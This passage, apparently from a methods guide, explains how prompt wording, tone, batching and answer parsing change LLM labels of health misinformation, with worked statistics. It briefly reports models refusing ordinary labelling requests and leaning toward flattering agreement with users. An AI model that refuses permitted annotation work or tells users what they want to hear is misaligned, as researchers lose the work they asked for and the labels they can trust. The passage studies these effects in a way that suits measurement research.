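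"Something about this post seems off" also implies a belief, so a model with this habit should flag more posts after that remark and fewer after "this looks fine to me". The effect should be largest on borderline posts, because the formula for the shift again contains p(1 − p), where p is now the model's original probability of agreeing. Shapira and colleagues demonstrated this mechanism for factual questions, but applying it to health labels is an inference. The mechanism would not explain an effect of ordinary politeness, which implies no opinion about the post. Why raters reward agreement is also partly conjecture. Shapira and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that raters who wrote the question may favour answers that repeat their own mistakes.

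### Safety training and refusals

Developers also train models to decline dangerous requests, and a post that recommends drinking bleach may resemble one closely enough to trigger a refusal. Models do refuse some labelling requests, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 has in stance tasks. Refusals change the results because the researcher has to either drop them or assign them a label. Suppose that, under the neutral prompt above, the model refused to label 20 of the 80 false posts it would have flagged. The apparent share of misinformation would fall from 45% to 39% if the researcher dropped the refusals, and to 35% if they counted them as "not misinformation".

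Gupta and Tanwisuth show that instructions can make refusals more or less common. More explicit instructions made the models more likely to refuse, but did not reliably make them better at recognising unsafe requests. The study did not compare models with and without safety training, or test alarmed wording. An alarmed labelling prompt could plausibly make a safety-trained model refuse to label health posts more often, but their results don't establish this.

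### Associations between tone and text

Models learn from human writing, in which people tend to sound alarmed about things they consider dangerous or false. An alarmed prompt might therefore make a model more likely to label a post "misinformation", even if the prompt contains no new evidence about the post.

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, suggest that learned associations of this kind explain their results. They added emotions to descriptions of everyday behaviour, such as buying a purebred puppy "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse", and had seven models rate how acceptable the behaviour was from 1 to 7. Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them, by more than a point in Qwen 3 8B but much less in GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. In a second test, emotional wording reversed the order of reasonable and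 unreasonable claims in up to 20% of cases. Human annotators showed no such systematic shift. Although remorse is a negative emotion, it raised the models' ratings. The models could have learned to associate remorse with forgiveness, since people often forgive someone who is sorry, but the experiment did not trace any rating back to the training text.

Other researchers have examined models' internal states. *TEMPER* (2026) compared emotional and neutral rewrites of quantitative problems in four models and found that the emotional ones shifted the internal states three to four times as far as the neutral ones. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, identified patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal states that correspond to emotion concepts such as "afraid" and "calm". The patterns responded to meaning as well as to emotional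 words, changing when the researchers raised the dose in a message about taking Tylenol from safe to dangerous. Artificially strengthening or weakening patterns changed the model's choices and its tendency to flatter users. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that this does not mean the model feels anything.

In the experiment closest to labelling, Zhou (2026, *FearCaut-Qwen*) had a 7-billion-parameter model judge photographs of 65 earthquake-damaged buildings, 37 of them unsafe. The model flagged 10 of the unsafe buildings and none of the others. Zhou then added a fear-related pattern, taken from unrelated pictures, to the model's internal states. With this pattern added, the model flagged 28 of the unsafe buildings and also 10 of the 28 others, a count inferred from the published figures. Its threshold for flagging a building fell sharply (c dropped by 1.5), and its ability to distinguish unsafe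 buildings from the others got somewhat worse (d′ dropped by 0.5). Adding a happiness pattern or a random one had no significant effect.

This shows that an emotion-related pattern can lower a model's threshold for reporting a hazard. But Zhou edited the internal states directly, so it is still a conjecture that a worried sentence in a labelling prompt would affect a health label in the same way.

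### Different reasoning modes

*Mind Your Tone*, by Dobariya and Kumar, offers a more speculative explanation, in which tone affects how much reasoning a model does before it answers. A neutral question might get a fast, shallow response, while a rude one might trigger longer reasoning. Flattery might push the model towards agreement, and threats might divert effort into safety checks. Dobariya and Kumar call this account a conjecture. Their only direct evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's response times varied by as much as 40% between tones, but response times can also vary with server load and prompt length.

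Dobariya and Kumar suggest that threats made Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more deeply and do better, but made GPT-5-nano use its reasoning on safety checks and do worse. An explanation that allows both outcomes would fit almost any result, and outside researchers cannot inspect these commercial models to see which process, if any, a prompt has triggered.

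## Designing a test that isolates the effect of wording

Researchers can test how wording affects a commercial model, even though they can't look inside it, by changing one sentence of a labelling prompt and seeing which labels change. But labels also change for other reasons. The model may give a different answer to the same prompt, the developer may have updated the model between runs, or the researcher's software may have parsed an answer incorrectly. A good test separates these effects from the effect of wording.

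Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an alarmed opening sentence, "These posts are spreading fast and we are very worried!", makes a model label more vaccine posts as misinformation. The procedure would be:

1. Fix the construct. Write down what counts as misinformation, by whose standard and as of what date, before reading any of the model's answers. Törnberg warns that researchers who skip this step can end up adopting the model's interpretation.
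2. Choose the posts. Include clear falsehoods, accurate claims, borderline posts and neutral ones that make no health claim.
3. Write variants that each differ from the original prompt in one respect.
4. Ask several people whether each variant asks the same question as the original, and rewrite or drop those that don't.
5. Send every variant with every post to every model, so that a difference between variants can't come from a difference between posts.
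6. Send the identical prompts several times. The disagreement between those runs shows how much change to expect when the wording stays the same.
7. Put one post and one variant in each call, start a new conversation every time, and shuffle the order of the calls. If the developer updates the model halfway through, the update will then affect all the variants about equally.
8. Record the model's exact version, the date, the settings, the full prompt and the raw answer.

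### Posts, controls and repeats

Borderline posts produce most of the changes, so the flip rate depends largely on how many of them the test set contains. Suppose 10% of the posts in a collection are borderline, and the alarmed sentence changes the label of 30% of those and 1% of the rest. The flip rate for the collection is 3.9%. In a test set that is half borderline, it is 15.5%. The researcher should report the two groups separately or weight them back to their real proportions. Each group also has to be large enough to measure the flip rate precisely. Törnberg suggests at least 20 to 30 texts per category for checking accuracy, but in a group of 25, one changed label moves the flip rate by 4 percentage points.

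The alarmed prompt differs from the original in length as well as tone. A third version with a calm sentence of similar length, such as "These posts come from a public collection of comments", separates the two effects. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) used a similar control in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*. When they had eight models code tweets on 25 variables at once, accuracy fell by 1.6 to 6.1 percentage points for seven of the models. They then added background text to a four-variable prompt to make it as long as the 25-variable one. The models did as well on it as on the short four-variable prompt, so the drop came from the number of tasks and not the length of the prompt.

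The position of the added sentence matters too. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends putting the task in the system prompt and the text in the user's message. If the alarmed sentence goes in the system prompt, the calm one should go there as well.

For step 4, Subasic and colleagues showed each pair of prompts to three people. A computed similarity score is a weaker check, because adding "or misleading" after "false" changes the question but barely changes the text. With hundreds of variants, researchers may have to use models for the first round of checking. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of whether models attend first to a living being or an object, had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite 285 prompts. Two other models compared each rewrite with its original, which left 262. The researchers then inspected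 50 rewrites and found no changes of meaning. If those 50 were a random sample, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%. When a test is about tone, the people checking should also say whether the alarmed version sounds alarmed.

Repeated runs matter most at higher temperatures. Subasic and colleagues found a kappa of 0.89 for identical prompts at a temperature close to 0, but only 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7. Researchers can't always choose the lower setting. Pipal and colleagues had to run GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano at temperature 1 because OpenAI had fixed it there. With such a model, researchers should run every prompt variant repeatedly and compare the share of runs that return each label.

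Törnberg advises against collecting labels through a chatbot's web page, where the researcher can't set the temperature or keep the version fixed. Ideally, the researcher would use a model they can download and keep, since companies withdraw old versions.

### Three ways of making variants

Writing the variants by hand gives the researcher the most control and is the obvious way to test a particular sentence. But people tend to think of wordings close to their own, and a researcher who has already seen some results may keep the versions that gave favorable ones. Barrie and colleagues recommend that anyone who edits variants by hand publish the full list.

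A paraphrasing model called PEGASUS, separate from the model that did the labelling, generated the prompt variants. It wrote ten at each of 25 temperatures, from 0.1 to 5.0, and the labelling model applied each variant to up to 500 texts. The instruction about the form of the answer stayed the same. Low temperatures gave close rewordings of the kind a colleague might write. High temperatures gave prompts that drifted in meaning or stopped making sense, so a loss of agreement that appears only there mostly reflects bad instructions. A loss of agreement among the close rewordings is more worrying, and it occurred in tasks that included labelling tweets as for or against Donald Trump.

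Paraphrasing can show that labels depend on wording, but it can't easily show which part of the wording matters, because one paraphrase may change the verb, clause order and politeness together. Subasic and colleagues sorted the differences between their model-written paraphrases into six kinds, such as role and sentence form, and found that none was consistently associated with higher agreement. A general paraphraser is also unlikely to produce an alarmed or suspicious prompt unless the researcher asks for one.

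A factorial design combines every option for one feature with every option for the others. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) varied four features in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*: whether the prompt included definitions, whether it asked for a label or numerical scores, whether it asked for an explanation, and whether it was long or concise. Each feature had two options, which made 16 prompts. The sentiment task had only eight because its dataset had no definitions. They tested the prompts on four tasks, including labelling the stance of replies to rumours, with three models from 2023, and collected 362,928 labels. Definitions made ChatGPT more accurate, but they made PaLM 2 and Falcon-7B less likely to return a usable answer on the tasks with many labels. Asking for an explanation led ChatGPT to label 34% more content as neutral.

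In the vaccine example, the researcher could cross three tones (neutral, alarmed, suspicious) with the presence or absence of a strict definition and with two label orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes". That makes 12 prompts. The design can reveal that one feature changes the effect of another, as in these invented shares of posts labelled misinformation:

| | Neutral tone | Alarmed tone | Difference |
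|---|---|---|---|
| With a strict definition | 40% | 42% | 2 points |
| Without one | 41% | 53% | 12 points |

The average effect of alarm is 7 points, but neither kind of prompt shows an effect of that size. We would expect this pattern if a model, like a human coder, inferred from the tone how strict to be when the instructions didn't specify. A test that varied tone but used only one definition would not reveal this pattern.

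A factorial design measures only the effects of the features included in it, and each extra feature with two options doubles the number of prompts. It can also rely on one sentence to represent a whole tone. "These posts are spreading fast and we are very worried!" expresses alarm, but it also asserts that the posts are spreading. The researcher should write several alarmed sentences and check whether they have similar effects before drawing conclusions about alarm in general.

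Running the 12 prompts five times each on 300 posts with three models takes 54,000 calls. At temperature 0, a researcher might repeat only the original prompt and run the others once, which reduces the total to 14,400. Barrie and colleagues put the cost of a scaled-down version of their own checks at roughly $3 to $150 with GPT-3.5, and found that small samples of the texts showed the main patterns for most datasets.

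### Why each call needs its own post

Sending posts in batches is much cheaper because the instructions go out only once per batch. Pipal and colleagues tested this on 3,962 tweets that experts had labelled. With up to 100 tweets per prompt, six of their eight models stayed within 2 percentage points of their accuracy when classifying one tweet at a time, and token costs fell by more than 80%.

Accuracy can stay the same while individual labels change. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small models (4 to 9 billion parameters) judge whether social media comments were harmful and whether students' short answers were correct, with 2,000 items per task. Shuffling the items into new batches of 25 changed 11% to 22% of the decisions. Rewording the instruction or renaming the item codes changed at most 4.2% to 8.4%, depending on the model and task. The models ranked the items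 about as well in batches as they did one at a time. For models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, new batches changed 6% to 15% of decisions.

When a model labels the twelfth post in a batch, its input includes the other posts and its own first eleven labels. Xie and Alanwar found that replacing only the labels with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing only the texts changed 9% to 26%. If a test of wording groups the posts differently for each variant, the grouping could therefore have a larger effect than the wording. Keeping the groups fixed would help, but the results would then apply only to those groups. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one per prompt and having the provider store the processed instructions for reuse, which recovers most of the savings from batching.

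Running prompt variants in the same batch can hide an effect of wording. In *Simulating Lay Health-Seeking Behavior with LLM Personas and Illness Vignettes*, a small preprint, Harada (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose what a fictional person would do about an illness, from resting to calling an ambulance. One prompt described the person in a short paragraph and the other in a list. When both prompts ran in the same batch, the choices matched in all 40 cases. In three rounds of running them separately on 24 cases, the choices differed in 0, 2 and 11 cases. Harada's explanation is that the model can copy its earlier answers in a shared batch.

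These numbers don't establish how much the wording mattered, because the 45.8% could be mostly run-to-run variation. The published agreement figures imply that the paragraph version's own choices differed between rounds in more than half of the cases on average. Harada also kept no logs of the requests and could not confirm the temperature. Still, a researcher who had stopped after the first experiment would have concluded that the wording made no difference.

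### Is prompt sensitivity a scoring error?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to prompt wording reported in earlier research came from the scoring. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 prompt templates for each set. When they scored Google's Gemma-2 by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When they instead let the model write its answer and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether it matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

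The rankings of the four open models on this set also became more consistent across templates, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Scoring doesn't need a second model, though. On mathematics problems, rules that recognise different ways of writing the same expression gave rankings almost as consistent as the judge's. Three students checked a sample of answers by hand, and their majority verdicts agreed closely with Gemini's.

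A similar scoring problem occurs in misinformation labelling. Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025), in *FLARE*, had GPT-4 Turbo sort 900 election-misinformation texts into six kinds of manipulation, such as conspiracy and trolling. It labelled each text six times, which makes 5,400 labels per prompt. They counted a text as a failure if none of its six runs produced a valid label in the required form:

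| Prompt | Failures out of 900 texts | Of which parsing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and short definitions | 13 | 0 |
| The same with two examples per category ("few-shot") | 476 | 337 |
| Fuller definitions, guiding questions and one example per category | 44 | 0 |

A parsing error means the software could not read the model's answer. In some cases, the model wrote "Classification: Conspiracy" where the software expected "Conspiracy" first. A researcher who counted parsing errors as "no manipulation" would have concluded that examples made the model far less likely to detect manipulation.

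Besides badly formatted answers, the 337 errors included answers such as "None" and "This text does not contain any manipulation", for which the label set had no category. One of the texts praised Tennessee for leading the country in innovation, so "None" looks like a sensible answer. Better software would recover the badly formatted answers, but answers like "None" need a better label set. Madhavan and colleagues tested only one model, and no systems that force a model to choose from a fixed list.

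To check quickly whether malformed answers are causing low agreement, Barrie and colleagues suggest removing them and recalculating agreement. When they did this for survey answers about the most important political issue, agreement rose sharply. Agreement hardly improved for predictions of how people would vote, based on short profiles, so the task itself was unstable.

Removing malformed answers can itself introduce bias if some prompts produce more of them than others. When Atreja and colleagues tested Falcon-7B on rumour stance, 72% of its answers were usable when they requested a label, but only 17% were when they requested scores. Calculating accuracy from only the usable answers would therefore compare the two prompts on different sets of posts. For each post, a test of wording should record whether two prompts produced the same label, different labels, or at least one unusable answer.

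### Stable averages and unstable items

Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have little effect on whether an answer is correct, but their hand-checked sample supports this only on average, not for individual questions. The sample contained 50 questions from each of the six sets, answered by one model per set under all 12 templates. Correctness stayed the same under every template for 73% of the questions, ranging from 52% on difficult graduate-level science questions to 88% on short factual ones. For the other 80 of the 300 questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others.

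That standard is demanding, since one differing result out of 12 makes a question count as inconsistent. The published kappa of 0.81 for the combined sample implies that two random templates led to different results for correctness on at most about 9% of the questions. However, a model that chose wrong option B under one template and wrong option C under another would count as consistent. Some of the changes may also be unrelated to wording. Hua and colleagues did not report a baseline from repeating identical prompts, and in the mathematics set they changed the worked examples along with the template.

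An average can stay still while its items change because the gains and losses cancel. Xie and Alanwar give the exact relation for a task with two possible labels:

flip rate = error rate of A + error rate of B − 2 × share of items that both get wrong

If prompts A and B each mislabel 20 posts out of 100, both have an accuracy of 80%, however many errors they share. The flip rate is zero if they mislabel the same 20 posts, 10% if they have 15 errors in common, and 40% if they have none in common. Standard deviations of accuracy, the main evidence in *Flaw or Artifact?*, can't distinguish between these cases.

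### From known answers to health labels

The scoring error that Hua and colleagues found should be smaller in most labelling projects, because "yes" and "no" are easier to read than a free-form answer. But when Subasic and colleagues had models answer yes or no to questions without a fixed answer, such as whether a reply in a conversation was interesting, average agreement across rewordings was still low. Kappas were between 0.26 and 0.39, compared with 0.69 for judging whether an answer followed from the evidence supplied. Kappa can exaggerate disagreement when nearly all the answers are the same. In 95% of the yes-or-no cases, the original prompt gave the same answer as most of the five versions.

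Ambiguous tasks seem more sensitive to trivial changes in the prompt. When Xie and Alanwar had models decide whether reviews deserved at least four stars, which is usually obvious from the text, such changes altered at most about 2% of decisions, compared with 4% to 8% for harmful comments and students' answers. Labeling misinformation is probably more like judging harmful comments, at least for borderline posts, so results from exam questions likely understate how many labels would change.

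The templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* also leave out the kinds of tone that matter most here, those that hint at which answer is right, such as "Something about this post seems off". Some templates vary the tone by presenting the task as a game show or a gritty tale from the backstreets, or by instructing the model to "channel your inner detective", but none of these suggests an answer. The small differences in accuracy between them are therefore weak evidence that a suspicious prompt would leave a health label unchanged.

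## Putting a number on sensitivity

Suppose the researcher from the previous section has run the test. A model has labelled the same 200 vaccine posts with the neutral prompt and again with the alarmed sentence added. These invented results count the posts it flagged as misinformation:

| | Alarmed prompt: flagged | Alarmed prompt: not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt: flagged | 56 | 4 | 60 |
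| Neutral prompt: not flagged | 28 | 112 | 140 |
| Total | 84 | 116 | 200 |

The label changed for 4 + 28 = 32 posts, so the flip rate is 16%. The share of flagged posts rose from 30% to 42%, so the net shift is 12 percentage points.

### Flip rate and net shift

A researcher who wants to publish a percentage needs the net shift. A twelve-point shift is about as large as the rise in anti-vaccine tweets after X dropped its COVID-19 misinformation policy, so a wording effect of this size could easily be mistaken for a finding. The flip rate matters more to someone who uses individual labels, for example to remove posts or compare the people who wrote them.

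If b posts are flagged only by the neutral prompt, c only by the alarmed one, and there are n posts in all, then:

flip rate = (b + c) / n

net shift = (c − b) / n

The net shift cannot exceed the flip rate, but it can be much smaller. If a polite prompt adds 16 posts to the flagged list and removes 16 others, its flip rate is also 16%, but its net shift is zero. The published percentage would stay the same, even though more than a quarter of the flagged posts would be different.

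Of the 32 labels that flipped under the alarmed prompt, 28 changed to "misinformation", as we would expect if alarm lowered the model's threshold for using that label. We can't tell from the table whether those 28 posts were falsehoods that the neutral prompt missed or accurate posts that the alarmed prompt wrongly flagged, because that requires knowing the correct labels.

McNemar's test checks whether the flips favour one direction more than chance would explain. If the alarmed sentence had no overall direction, each flip would be like a coin toss, and about 16 of the 32 would go each way. The statistic is:

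(b − c)² / (b + c) = 24² / 32 = 18

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 18 or more about twice in 100,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the net shift runs from about 7 to 17 points. Both prompts were run on the same posts, so comparing 30% with 42% as if they came from separate samples is a mistake, though a common one, and it lowers the statistic to 6.25.

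McNemar's statistic is 0 for the polite prompt, although that prompt changed just as many labels. A non-significant result therefore isn't evidence that the labels are stable.

### Subtracting run-to-run variation

The researcher also ran the neutral prompt a second time, and 6 of the 200 labels changed, a flip rate of 3% with no change in wording. Subtracting this from 16% leaves at most about 13 percentage points due to the wording, provided the labels from the alarmed prompt vary at least as much between runs as those from the neutral one.

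The reason for that condition is a short piece of algebra. If a post has a probability p of being flagged under the neutral prompt and q under the alarmed one, then:

chance that the two labels differ = average chance that a repeated run differs + (p − q)²

The average covers both prompts, so the researcher should repeat the alarmed prompt too. If its repeated runs differed for 7% of posts, the average would be 5%, leaving 11 percentage points attributable to the wording.

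The last term is a square, so small changes in probability add very little to it. For the earlier borderline post, which fell from 55% to 45%, the term is only 0.1² = 0.01. A wording that lowered the probability by 10 points for every post in a collection would barely raise the flip rate above the rate between repeated runs. It would still produce a net shift of 10 points, because random flips go in both directions and mostly cancel. A researcher who finds no excess flips should also check the net shift.

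### Agreement beyond chance

Two prompts will agree on many posts by luck, especially if both flag very few. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The neutral and alarmed prompts produced the same label for 168 posts, or 84%. If each prompt's labels had been random, with 30% and 42% of posts still flagged, both prompts would have flagged 0.30 × 0.42 of the posts and both would have passed 0.70 × 0.58. Their labels would then have matched on 53.2% of posts by chance, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.532) / (1 − 0.532), or about 0.66.

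Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the flip rate, 0.16. Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool of all 400 differ. Since 144 are "misinformation" and 256 are not, that probability is 2 × 144 × 256 / (400 × 399), or 0.462, which makes alpha about 0.65. Alpha is slightly lower than kappa because kappa uses each prompt's own rate of flagging, while alpha uses a common rate, so the net shift counts as disagreement. Alpha also works with any number of coders, with missing labels, and with numerical scales where a large disagreement should count for more than a small one.

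Both measures depend heavily on how common the flagged category is. All three comparisons below have the same flip rate:

| Compared with the neutral prompt | Flagged by both | Neutral only | Other only | Neither | Net shift | Kappa | Alpha | McNemar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed prompt | 56 | 4 | 28 | 112 | 12 points | 0.66 | 0.65 | 18 |
| Polite prompt | 44 | 16 | 16 | 124 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
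| Polite prompt, less misinformation | 4 | 16 | 16 | 164 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |

The value of 0.11 in the last row is a fair measure if the researcher wants a list of misinformation posts, since the two lists of 20 have only 4 posts in common. It would mislead as evidence that the model had become more sensitive to wording, because the same share of labels changed. Reporting the four counts lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

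### The prompt stability score

With more than two prompts, observed disagreement is the average flip rate over all pairs of prompts. The prompt stability score is based on this measure. To compute the score, Barrie and colleagues calculate Krippendorff's alpha with prompts or repeated runs in place of human coders. Alpha is decades old, but they contributed a procedure and a free Python package.

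The same-prompt version measures run-to-run variation. Barrie and colleagues ran each prompt 30 times on up to 500 texts and recalculated alpha after every run, which shows how many runs the score takes to settle. They also calculated alpha for each pair of consecutive runs to catch sudden changes.

The between-prompt version compares the machine-written paraphrases described in the previous section and gives one score for each paraphraser temperature. The scores at low temperatures, where the paraphrases stay close to the original prompt, matter most. The labelling model has its own temperature, which Barrie and colleagues kept at 0.1 throughout.

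They tried this on six datasets, with two labelling tasks each, and collected about 3.1 million labels. The texts were tweets by US senators, news articles, British party manifestos, tweets about Donald Trump, survey answers and short profiles of voters. None of the tasks concerned health misinformation, although the issue categories for the survey answers included coronavirus.

Most tasks gave stable results when the same prompt was repeated. The clearest exception was predicting a person's vote from a profile with no political information. Paraphrasing the prompt had a larger effect. For seven of the twelve tasks, the score quickly dropped below 0.8 or fluctuated widely, even at fairly low paraphraser temperatures. These seven included both versions of the political stance task, one with the options "negative" and "positive" and the other with "none" as well.

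The stance prompt may be partly responsible. The model had to say which stance towards Trump a political scientist would find in the text, but the prompt included no definition of stance and no instructions for handling sarcasm or mixed opinions. A paraphrase of such a short prompt can easily change the little guidance it contains. A vaccine prompt with written definitions might do better, but this experiment did not test that.

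The model used in the main runs, GPT-3.5, is also old. When Barrie and colleagues repeated four of the least stable tasks with GPT-4o mini, the labels became more stable in three of them, including stance with three options, but not in vote prediction from sparse profiles. Current models may well be more stable still, so the stance result is a reason to run the check on a new project, but not an estimate of how today's models behave.

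### The 0.8 guide value

Barrie and colleagues borrow 0.8 as a guide from research on human coders, and stress that it isn't a pass mark. A score comfortably above it suggests the researcher can go on to check accuracy. If the score is lower, they advise looking at the paraphrases that caused the disagreement, tightening the definitions, or trying another model.

The same guide value for alpha can correspond to very different flip rates, depending on how many posts the model flags. With two labels, an alpha of 0.8 means that the average flip rate is a fifth of the disagreement expected by chance. The flip rate is then 10% if the model flags half the posts, but about 2% if it flags 5% of them, and run-to-run variation alone could exceed 2%.

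A score from a small sample also needs a margin of error. Barrie and colleagues estimate it with a bootstrap, in which a computer randomly draws the same number of labels from the results, with replacement, and recalculates alpha. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the values as the interval. According to their appendix, the package draws individual labels. Drawing whole posts, with all their labels, would be safer, because a new sample would contain different posts and some posts are harder to classify than others. For the neutral and alarmed prompts, drawing whole posts gives an interval for alpha of roughly 0.54 to 0.76, so the measured 0.65 is below 0.8 by more than chance would explain.

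The full set of runs cost about $158 with GPT-3.5. At August 2025 prices, it would have cost about $800 with GPT-4o and $44 with DeepSeek-V3. Long texts account for most of the cost. The full-length news articles alone cost about $100, compared with $4 for one of the stance tasks.

### Measures that use probabilities or correct answers

A flip rate treats a post that moved from 51% to 49% in the same way as one that moved from 99% to 1%. It also misses any change that leaves the most probable label in place. POSIX, the index by Chatterjee and colleagues, uses the probabilities instead. For each pair of prompts, it takes the answer that the model gave to one prompt and calculates how much less or more probable that answer becomes under the other:

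| log ( probability of the answer under the other prompt / probability under its own prompt ) |

The vertical bars mean the sign is ignored. POSIX divides each value by the length of the answer in tokens and averages over all pairs of prompts and all items. With a one-token answer, the value is log(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20, for the borderline post that moved from 55% to 45%, and about 0.02 for the clear post that moved from 95% to 93%. The flip rate would count the first post as a full change and the second as no change.

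Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight open models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in their main comparison. Adding one worked example to the prompt nearly always lowered the index. For Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, the example cut sensitivity to layout from 1.12 to 0.51.

Calculating POSIX requires the probability of a particular answer under a prompt that may have produced a different one, and many commercial providers hide these probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a guide to using its models through OpenAI's software, lists the probability field as always empty. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted a GPT-5 series error message saying that the probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", though the user could still get some from GPT-5.1. When a model's probabilities are hidden, a researcher can run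 each prompt many times and count how often each label appears. This works for "yes" and "no", but 50 runs per prompt would still leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points for a borderline post.

*ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure, PromptSensiScore, that needs correct answers but not probabilities. For each item, it scores every prompt's answer as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, takes the difference for every pair of prompts, and averages the results. PromptSensiScore is abbreviated to PSS, like Barrie and colleagues' prompt stability score, but a high PromptSensiScore means instability rather than stability.

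With two labels, the ProSA measure equals the flip rate. If two prompts produce different labels for whether a post is misinformation, exactly one of the labels is correct, so the measure is 0.16 for the 200 posts whatever the correct labels are. With three or more labels, the measure can be lower than the flip rate because it doesn't count changes from one wrong label to another. For stance labels such as "for", "against" and "neutral", the flip rate is therefore more complete and easier to obtain.

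### Dividing the variation between posts, prompts and runs

Pairwise measures become awkward when a test has a dozen prompts and several runs of each. A regression can handle all of them at once by treating each label, coded 1 for "misinformation" and 0 for "not misinformation", as a sum:

label = overall average + post effect + prompt effect + post-by-prompt effect + run effect

The post effect is how readily that post gets flagged under any prompt. The prompt effect is how much more a given prompt flags in general. The post-by-prompt effect covers changes specific to one post, and the run effect is what differs when the identical prompt runs again. Statisticians call this a mixed-effects or random-effects model, and it estimates how much each part varies. For the 200 posts, with the 3% flip rate for repeated runs applied to both prompts, the variances are:

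| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between posts | 0.155 | 66% |
| Overall difference between prompts | 0.007 | 3% |
| Effects of a prompt on particular posts | 0.058 | 25% |
| Repeated runs | 0.015 | 6% |

The 3% for the overall difference between prompts represents the same 12-point net shift as before. The percentage is small because posts differ so much from one another that even a large shift explains little of the variation in single labels. In a real example from Reiter and colleagues, task-design choices together explained less than 1% of the variation in labels for offensive language, yet putting tweets in batches lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average.

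A researcher who wants to know how far to trust a published percentage has to calculate the variance of that percentage instead. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a general formula. With one model and one temperature, and with N posts, V prompts and R runs of each, it reduces to:

variance of the percentage = post / N + prompt / V + post-by-prompt / (N × V) + run / (N × V × R)

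The prompt term is the only one not divided by N, the number of posts, so labelling more posts does not reduce it. With one prompt, the standard error is 8.9 percentage points for 200 posts and still 8.3 for 10,000. Averaging over ten prompts with 200 posts lowers the standard error to 3.9.

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and aren't a realistic margin of error. Two prompts are far too few to estimate how much prompts vary, and the researcher chose the alarmed one because it might have an effect. The formula applies when prompts resemble a random sample of the wordings someone might reasonably have used for the same question. To measure the effect of alarm, the regression should treat tone as a fixed effect and the individual sentences, several alarmed and several neutral, as a random effect. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025)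 adds that the regression may need to let a condition's effect vary from item to item, which makes sense here because the classifications of borderline posts change more.

Confidence intervals can be too narrow when researchers leave the prompt term out. Messing shows this in a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of model answers. He calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one prompt and one judging model. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the intervals contained the average over all the prompts and judges, because the extra data had narrowed the intervals without moving them closer to that average.

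Wording sometimes has little overall effect. When Messing had three models judge 141 answers for safety under five prompts, the overall effect of wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score, while the choice of judging model accounted for 44%. Another 12% came from wording affecting the three models differently, which the overall effect doesn't include. Errors in reading answers can inflate wording's share. On multiple-choice questions, that share was 2.7%, but it would have been 70% if Messing had included a prompt that led to cut-off answers and scored those as wrong.

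Reiter and colleagues varied the task design and the model rather than the wording, and their margins of error grew even more. For 3,000 tweets, random sampling alone gave a margin of 1.5 points on the share labelled offensive. The margin rose to 1.6 points after adding run-to-run variation, 11.1 after adding task design, and 12.8 after adding the choice of model.

A regression can separate the post-by-prompt effect from the run effect only if the researcher runs the same prompt on the same post more than once. Without repeats, the 25% and 6% in the table would merge into a single 31%, and the researcher might wrongly attribute all of it to the wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) calls this mistake the "sampling fallacy". *Brittlebench* (2026) used one run per item and wording, so it treats its estimate for prompts as an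 upper limit. Averaging several runs reduces the problem but does not remove it, as *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) points out. An average of five runs still contains a fifth of the run-to-run variance.

### How much change is normal?

The alarmed prompt would pass one rule of thumb and fail two others. Liu writes that human annotation projects usually regard disagreement above about 20% as a problem, so a flip rate of 16% would pass. Zhuo and colleagues generally consider a model robust when their measure is below 0.1, so 0.16 would fail. An alpha of 0.65 is also below the guide value of 0.8. None of these thresholds comes from a study of people given reworded instructions for the same task.

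Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) ran that comparison in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* They altered a basic labelling instruction in many ways, including synonyms, typing errors, capital letters, reordered labels, added definitions and emotional remarks such as a request to be careful. Five open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered each version 100 times per text on four tasks. For two of the tasks, rating offensiveness and naming the writer's emotion, the researchers also recruited people in the United States. Ten annotators labelled each text under each of ten instructions per task, the basic one and nine altered ones. Each annotator saw only one version of a task, so nobody could notice the change and try to be consistent.

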